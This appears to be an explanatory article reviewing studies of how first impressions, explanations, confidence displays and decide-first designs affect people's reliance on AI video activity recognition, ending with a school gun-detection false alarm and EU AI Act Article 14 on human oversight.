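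The link to over-reliance is less direct. The system searched for activities but did not show whether the staff had followed a rule, so the researchers couldn't count how often people accepted a wrong answer and instead inferred over-reliance from the number of wrong decisions. Tiredness could also have caused these errors, because the strengths-first group reached the harder rules at the end, when they may have been less careful. A third group with the two kinds of rule mixed together would have helped tell these causes apart, as would a count of errors for each rule. If over-reliance was the cause, the extra mistakes should be on the rules where the system was wrong.

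The effects are also modest. The order of the rules accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's errors and in their estimates of the strengths. Four differences between the two orders, including the one in reported use of explanations, are significant at the usual 5% level, but none would be at 1%, and the difference in confidence about the strengths only just passes 5%. The researchers analysed at least 11 measures, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance.

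### More confidence without better predictions

The researchers expected explanations to weaken or remove the effect of order on reliance, and to improve people's decisions and mental models, but they found no evidence of any of these effects. People with explanations predicted the system's output correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for people without them.

Both figures amount to about seven correct predictions out of 12, when guessing would average six. Nourani and colleagues describe this as barely better than guessing. The result is too consistent across people to be pure luck, but it would do little to help someone decide which answers to check. As in their earlier experiment with mismatched explanations, explanations did not improve predictions, but this time people who saw them were more confident.

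Confidence rose most clearly among participants who saw the system's weaknesses first. Without explanations, they were less confident in their predictions than those who saw its strengths first. Explanations eliminated this difference without making their predictions more accurate, so explanations can remove justified doubt.

People who saw explanations needed fewer searches per rule, perhaps because they could settle a question from one video instead of rewording the search. They didn't finish significantly faster, though, so they probably spent the time they saved reading the explanations or watching more of each video.

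Participants found the video segments much more useful than the ranked activities and component scores, and reported using them much more. Those who saw the system's weaknesses first reported using explanations less than those who saw its strengths first. This second result is less certain because the analysis treated the 162 ratings from 54 participants as if each came from a different person. The researchers also write that the strengths-first group found the explanations more helpful, but they report a significant difference only for use.

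### The same experiment in two other papers

*Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) is a preliminary account. It reports that 120 people were recruited and 114 analysed, but its test values are identical to those in the 2021 paper and fit a sample of 110. It also gives the actual accuracy of the system's strengths, which was above 92% for each component. According to this account, all participants saw the same search screen, which used a relevant frame from each matching video as its thumbnail. The 2021 paper says that only the explanation groups saw relevant frames and that the others saw the middle frame of each video. If the earlier description is right, the groups without explanations had some help in finding the evidence, which would make any benefit of explanations harder to detect.

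*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) republishes the experiment, with the same 110 people, so it isn't a replication. It goes further than its results when it concludes that explanations tempered over-reliance among people who saw the system's strengths first and led to more accurate mental models. Its statistics show no effect of explanations on errors or on estimates of accuracy, and no sign that explanations changed the effect of order on errors.

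The new part of the article is a conceptual model of how experience influences users. It separates what people bring to a system, such as expertise and earlier encounters with AI, from what they learn while using it. Each interaction changes their expectations, which affect the next interaction. The model organises earlier findings but makes no numerical predictions, and the researchers did not test it.

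### Trained eyes and early errors

An early error leaves a bad impression only if the user notices it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, using photographs of insects and other arthropods instead of video. Some of their 116 participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the others knew little or nothing about the subject.

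All participants reviewed the same 40 photographs, each with a label and a heat map. An entomologist simulated the classifier by writing the labels and marking the regions she would have used herself. The labels were right on 19 photographs and wrong on 21. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

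Trained people who started with the wrong labels trusted the system less on average than any other group. Those who started with the right labels changed their ratings the most, because they noticed when the errors began. Novices trusted the system about equally whichever labels they saw first. They often couldn't tell that a label was wrong, and the procedure didn't include telling them.

Most kitchen users are closer to the trained group because they can already recognise common ingredients such as carrots. The same is true of a nurse watching a patient get out of bed. These users know nothing about machine learning, but they can see many of the system's mistakes, and a few bad ones on the first day could discourage them from using it. When they can't judge an activity from the footage, they are in the same position as the novices and may go on trusting a system that is often wrong.

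The insect study was an extreme case, with 21 errors in a row at either the start or the end. It also measured trust through ratings, and people don't always act on the trust they report.

### Later tests

Other researchers have found some support for anchoring. Nourani and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Kim and others, in which early errors reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while later errors reduced it only temporarily. They also describe a 2021 study by Tolmeijer and others, which tested people in three sessions over six days and changed the system's accuracy between sessions. First impressions carried over from one session to the next, especially when the system was accurate in only one of the three.

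In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked people to correct a simulated system that located objects in images. Correcting it lowered people's trust and their estimates of its accuracy, but the order in which they used better and worse versions across sessions did not significantly affect trust. Fixing an error may make it easier to remember than the many answers that needed no correction. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, add that the effects of giving feedback depend on how subjective the task is. That could matter for video, where people disagree about when someone starts to eat.

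The largest test is in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026). The paper concerns explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to improve the model. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. They didn't know that the classifier was fictitious.

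In the first experiment, 359 people each reviewed 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were right. For one group, accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered. These are the averages for wrong boxes:

| When most errors came | Easy images | Difficult images |
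|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Evenly spread | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Late | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Half of the wrong boxes missed the face completely and half overlapped it by a quarter, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would score 0.125. All three groups came close to this score on easy images. On difficult ones, people who had seen many errors early stayed closer to it than the other two groups. As in the 2021 result, early errors made people rely less on wrong output, but the effect was small. The groups gave almost the same ratings of trust and accuracy, and their corrections were about equally good overall.

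In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The classifier's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%. Participants then waited five seconds for what they were told was a model update, and everyone got the same second session with 60% accuracy. Agreement in the second session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, which was not a significant difference, and trust didn't differ either. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. Tolmeijer and others found that impressions lasted for days, so the announcement of an update may matter more than the break between sessions.

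Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of interactive correction. That seems right for their task, but it doesn't refute the kitchen result. Their participants had to look at every image and act on it, and could usually see where the face was. Kitchen users chose which videos to open and could skip most of them. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment with video, so the strength of anchoring in video review is still uncertain.

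The difference between easy and difficult images suggests that anchoring might matter most when people can't see for themselves whether the output is right, because they may then fall back on their first impression. This would also fit the insect study, where trained people noticed the early errors and novices had no bad experience to remember. It is a guess, because no video study has varied both the order of errors and how easy they are to see.

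### Errors that a user never sees

Users of a video system don't see many of its errors, so they often learn little from experience that would correct their first impressions and limit the harm these do.

In the kitchen experiment, one search for someone peeling an onion returned 10 matches and 20 non-matches. A user can find false matches by opening the 10 videos, but has to watch the other 20 to find any onion peeling that the system missed. Participants spent about 20 minutes on all nine rules, while watching these 30 videos once would take an hour even if each lasted only two minutes. Nourani and colleagues expect that participants overlooked many of the activities that the system missed, and suspect that this is why the groups did not differ in their knowledge of the system's weaknesses.

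When the system misses an activity, a user can reach the wrong conclusion and still come away with a better opinion of the system. For example, if the staff used pineapples on four days and the system found only three of them, the user would wrongly conclude that the staff had followed the rule about pineapples. All the matches would be correct, and nothing on the screen would suggest a problem.

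The researchers' measure of accuracy has the same gap. They compared people's estimates with the system's positive predictive value, the share of its matches that are right. If pineapples appear in eight videos and the system finds three, with no false matches, its positive predictive value is 100% even though it missed five. Someone who called pineapples a weakness would be right about the misses but score badly on this measure.

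First impressions, good or bad, can also limit the evidence users see that could change their minds. Users who trust the system check fewer of its answers and so find fewer errors, while those who distrust it may stop using it and never discover what it does well.

Even a careful user may not learn much about a system's errors. If the system makes eight errors in 100 answers and half are missed activities, a user who watches the segment behind every yes but accepts every no can find at most four. Those four might involve a pineapple, an orange, a peeler and a sink, which is too little to show a pattern. Checking one object thoroughly also takes a long time, because even 20 correct answers in a row about pineapples would rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 14%.

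In the 2020 experiment with mismatched explanations, people saw the correct answer after every question, but participants in the 2021 study got no such feedback on the rules. A restaurant owner or a ward manager wouldn't get that feedback either, unless someone else had watched the footage.

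## Interface choices that help or hinder error detection

When a restaurant owner gets no feedback on the system's answers, the errors she finds depend largely on what the screen shows. Suppose a cook cuts a carrot for ten seconds and then an orange for ten seconds, and the system labels all 20 seconds "cut carrot". These invented scores are its average confidence in three labels:

| Seconds | Food on the board | "Cut" | "Carrot" | "Orange" |
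|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Carrot | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 11–20 | Orange | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

If the screen shows one segment with average scores, "carrot" gets 73% and nothing suggests that the food changed. Adding alternative labels shows "orange" at about 24%, which gives the owner a reason to doubt the result but doesn't show her where to look. If the screen shows each label's score over time, she can see "carrot" fall and "orange" rise after ten seconds, and go straight to the mistake.

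### Short windows or whole activities

Single-frame labels expose brief errors that segments smooth over, but there are far too many of them to review.

*Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers* (Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar choice with data from home sensors instead of video. Door sensors, pressure mats and a smartwatch record what a resident does, and a classifier labels short windows of the data. If the resident spends 90 minutes making lasagne and the classifier outputs a label every 30 seconds, a carer could get 180 separate explanations. The paper's method, DeXAR++, joins consecutive windows with the same label into one activity and explains it with a sentence and a simple chart.

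DeXAR++ drops activities that contain too few confident predictions. With one of the two classifiers tested, 88.7% of the remaining activities were correct, where "correct" means that about 90% or more of an activity's windows had the right label. The method discarded 12.5% of all windows, and just over half of these were misclassified. The rest, nearly 6% of all windows, were correctly labelled, so a carer might never hear of some activities that the classifier had recognised.

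Merging overlapping windows can also distort the explanation. For each second, DeXAR++ keeps the highest importance that a sensor event had in any window covering that second. The windows last 16 seconds and start about three seconds apart, so each second falls into about five of them. An event that mattered in only one window can therefore look as important as one that mattered in all five.

In the user study, 121 people rated explanations of whole activities from 1 to 5. The ratings seemed higher than those for DeXAR, an earlier version that explains each short time window. But different people rated DeXAR in a separate study, so Arrotta and colleagues treat the improvement as unconfirmed. Participants saw only correctly classified activities, so the ratings don't show whether either version helps people notice errors.

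An automatic test in the same paper did include errors. It scored how well each explanation fits common sense about the activity. Standing at a lit stove fits cooking, for example, while watching television doesn't fit eating. A score of 1 is a perfect fit:

| Explanation method | Short windows, right label | Short windows, wrong label | Whole activities, right label | Whole activities, wrong label |
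|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Prototypes | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

People rated Model Prototypes highest. It uses a classifier that compares new data with typical examples it has learned. But its explanations of wrong labels fit common sense almost as well as those of right ones, so they would give a carer little reason to doubt a wrong label. With LIME, explaining whole activities widened the gap in common-sense fit between right and wrong labels from 0.12 to 0.28. LIME might therefore expose errors better, even though people liked it less, but someone would have to test this with wrong labels and real users.

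### DETOXER and the labels nobody asked about

The kitchen system's query screen shows segments that match the question fully or partly. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *DETOXER*, describe a debugging tool for the same pair of models that shows labels whether or not anyone asked about them. It has three levels:

| Level | What the user sees | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | A coloured row for each label under the progress bar, showing the model's confidence second by second | Gaps, flickering labels and rival labels |
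| Video | The five most relevant labels, with the video's rates of false positives and false negatives | Videos in which the model makes many errors of either kind |
| Dataset | Overall accuracy and error rates, with bar charts of both error rates for each object | Objects that the model often invents or misses |

A false positive is a label for something that isn't in the video, and a false negative is a missing label for something that is. In one example, a cook is cutting a potato, and the rows for "cut" and "cutting board" continue while the "potato" row has gaps. The user can play those seconds to find out whether the model missed the potato or is wrong about the cutting.

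By comparing rows in the tool, the researchers found that the model labelled cucumbers as pineapples. They also found that it tended to miss bowls because its confidence in them was too low (0.2 to 0.6). The "cut" and "peel" rows broke into pieces of one or two seconds, although people normally cut and peel for longer.

In the laboratory videos, the model missed the salt bottle about 70% of the time, although its overall accuracy was around 84%. It almost always missed the bottle when the labels "get" and "pipette" were also present. Someone checking whether technicians follow a protocol would need to know this, but a screen that listed only the detected activities would not show it.

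The coloured rows could help a lay user most when the system's answer is "no". If the answer is that nobody used a bowl, the user could first watch the stretches where "bowl" had middling confidence. This is quicker than watching the whole video, but it won't reveal a bowl to which the model gave almost no probability.

In DETOXER's evaluation, fifteen computing students spent up to 30 minutes looking for errors and describing them aloud. They reported using the coloured rows significantly more than the dataset-level charts and metrics. Around 40% said the rows drew their attention to false positives and false negatives at the same time. Two thirds worked through individual videos, 13% started from the dataset-level charts, and the rest combined both approaches. The evaluation offers little evidence on how many errors people would catch.

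Nourani and colleagues conclude that general users can understand and use the design effectively. This conclusion is broader than the study supports, because all the participants came from computing fields and had some familiarity with debugging software. The study also had no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people found or missed.

### Which parts suit lay users

DETOXER can calculate error rates only for footage that annotators have already labelled. Developers have such footage, but a ward manager's new recordings come without these labels. The coloured rows need only the model's own probabilities, so they would work on new footage.

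The rates are also easy to misread. DETOXER calculates them as follows:

false positive rate = false positives / all frames where the label should be absent

false negative rate = false negatives / all frames where the label should be present

Suppose a pineapple is visible in 200 of a video's 3,000 frames. The model labels 150 of these frames "pineapple", along with 140 of the other 2,800. Its false positive rate is 140 / 2,800 = 5%, and its false negative rate is 50 / 200 = 25%. But 140 of the 290 "pineapple" labels are wrong (48%), so a user who took the 5% to mean that the label is nearly always right would be mistaken.

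The order of DETOXER's rows also depends on annotations. The formula multiplies the number of frames with a label by the label's F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines false positives and false negatives, and ranks labels higher if they appear early. A label that is wrong every time it appears has an F1 score of zero, so it drops to the bottom of the list. A lay version could instead show the rows for the labels in the user's question and the strongest competing labels. In the carrot and orange example, three rows would be enough.

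### Confidence as a number, a bar or a timeline

A number such as 73% looks precise. Bars make it easy to compare several candidates without drawing attention to differences of one or two points. A coloured timeline is less exact, because few people can tell 0.6 from 0.7 by colour, but it shows changes within a segment and covers footage outside the segments.

Experiments on showing users a model's confidence as a number have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one by Zhang and others in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust in a model. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found no significant difference when they added a confidence percentage to an explanation, though they showed it only when their simulated AI was uncertain. Neither experiment used video or compared confidence scores with timelines.

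### Evidence against the answer

Most displays present only evidence that supports the answer. For "cut carrot", this might be the knife, the board and the orange colour of the food, all of which would also be there if the food were an orange. The model's confidence of 0.42 for "orange" is evidence against the answer, and showing it helps the user know what to look for. But a display can show such evidence only if the model detected it. If the model's confidence for "orange" were 0.01, the display could show little evidence against "carrot".

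*AI Knows Best?* (2025) suggests that adding written reasons can do harm. In a tutoring task, these reasons significantly increased the share of wrong decisions people made when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while highlighting had no significant effect. When shown only the AI's label, tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of these cases, compared with 76% for people recruited online, so experience in the subject appears to have helped, but not very much. For a video system, the result favours marking the relevant footage over adding written reasons for the answer.

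Interfaces can also ask users why the answer might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says an earlier experiment showed that this reduces over-reliance. The source appears to be Buçinca and colleagues, who tested designs that delayed or hid the AI's suggestion but report none that asked users why it might be wrong.

### Asking users to decide first

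People who see the AI's answer first may look only for evidence that fits it. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants made a decision before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

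| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best.

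Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was correct, people got about 72% right if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with the forcing designs. These are rough estimates from adjusted averages, and the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the forcing designs reduced some over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

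Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their trust in the system and willingness to use it did not differ significantly. Participants who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer who chooses a design by its ratings might pick one that lets more errors through. On the full task of picking both ingredients, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

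Later work has found a similar tradeoff between the two kinds of error. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people worked on ten tasks with AI advice, and some had to make decisions about the intermediate steps. Those who made these decisions did as well as or better than the others on the three tasks with misleading advice, but worse than the control group on the seven tasks with correct advice. On average, participants got 66% right, below the AI's 70%.

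*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and has the person and the AI judge each case independently before combining their answers. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's answer as advice, even with an explanation, except when people did no better than chance. According to the paper, people can't distinguish right from wrong advice well enough, and they follow advice too rarely overall. Extra delays might help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

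People who decide before seeing the AI's output may defend their first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until a professional has recorded an estimate, the evidence and a confidence level. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or reinforce the professional's own mistakes.

Making users wait or decide first could add much more time to reviewing a video than a photograph. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a review of 100 answers. Users who decide first may also have to watch a whole video to find an activity that the system could have marked. These delays might cancel out much of the time that explanations saved in the 2020 kitchen experiment.

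When the answer is "yes", a faster version may be possible. The system could play the ten-second segment without its label, ask the user what the cook is cutting, and then reveal "carrot". The user still wouldn't have to search for the segment. This wouldn't work when the answer is "no", because there is no such segment to play.

### Explanations that make people feel less responsible

An explanation may also make users feel that the decision is no longer theirs. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to decide whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants answered once, then received an AI recommendation and could change their answer. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the recommendation. The researchers altered the AI's inputs so that it was right half of the time.

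On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. People who found the AI more transparent made more switches of both kinds. In the researchers' statistical model, harmful switches (from right to wrong) are associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and with holding the AI responsible for the result. When these two factors are controlled for, transparency is associated with fewer harmful switches.

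This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Participants reported their trust and sense of responsibility after the tasks, so the study can't show that these feelings caused the switches. Showing an explanation correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. In the statistical model, explanations raised perceived transparency by 0.192, and transparency had a total effect of 0.173 on harmful switches, so the effect of explanations through transparency was only about 0.03. The AI was also no more accurate than a coin flip, so following it more often couldn't have helped.

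Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards, such as reminding users that the final decision is theirs or asking them to justify any change of mind. They didn't test these, but asking for reasons would at least leave a record that a supervisor could check.

### Showing known failures at the start

An introduction to the kitchen system could include a clip in which the system labels a cucumber "pineapple" and another in which it misses a bowl. The user would then know what to look for without discovering these errors over weeks of use. DETOXER's error rates could help developers choose the clips.

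There is little direct evidence on how well this works. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends explaining a model's goals and limits to users, because this can set expectations. But Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision worked better than earlier training. So a warning about cucumbers might be more useful when someone searches for pineapples than in a tutorial a month earlier.

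Showing only failures could also lead people to underestimate the system, as a bad start did in the 2021 experiment with restaurant rules. The introduction should probably include typical successes too, along with how often each kind of error occurs.

### A crisp packet mistaken for a gun

A false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how an error can persist after people catch it. The school's software, Omnilert, searches individual camera images for guns. This is object detection rather than activity recognition, but as in activity recognition, the users had to check a label against footage.

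On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun detection software flagged a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps. Omnilert's reviewers thought the image looked like a gun and approved the alert. According to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (2025), they sent school officials the image, a short video and the camera's location.

The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) starts with the alert at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at the student and handcuffed him before they found that he had only a crisp packet.

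The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, The Banner reported, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the separate message about the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds. The investigators recommended that staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Putting the word "cancelled" across the image would be an even simpler safeguard.

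Like the reviewers and the principal, the officers reportedly had the evidence. Four students sued the school district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Their lawyer says that all the officers had photographs of the student with the packet (Kelleher, *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that the officers didn't examine the picture before drawing their guns (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

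The alert may also have overstated the danger. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to police. If similar ratings were common among those alerts, the rating couldn't have meant a 90% chance of a gun, and the record of past alerts would have been more informative than the rating.

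Omnilert attributed the alert to the lighting, the packet's colours and the way the student held it, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of his hand. Rerunning the software with first the packet and then the hand blurred could help show what triggered the alert. Knowing the cause would help developers fix the error, but the school's safety staff rejected the alert without knowing it.

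### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date covers the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. A video system that checks whether kitchen staff follow the rules could fall under the earlier date, because the list includes monitoring workers' behaviour.

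Article 14 doesn't prescribe a particular display, so a provider could choose timelines, rival labels or a decide-first design. Matschak and colleagues warn that requiring more explainability may not be enough if transparency increases over-reliance. Article 14 partly addresses this by naming over-reliance as a risk, but awareness alone may not change what people do. Providers could test their displays by showing users deliberately wrong labels and counting how many they accept. The Kenwood case is a reason to extend the test beyond the first reviewer and check whether everyone who received the alert also learns that it was false.
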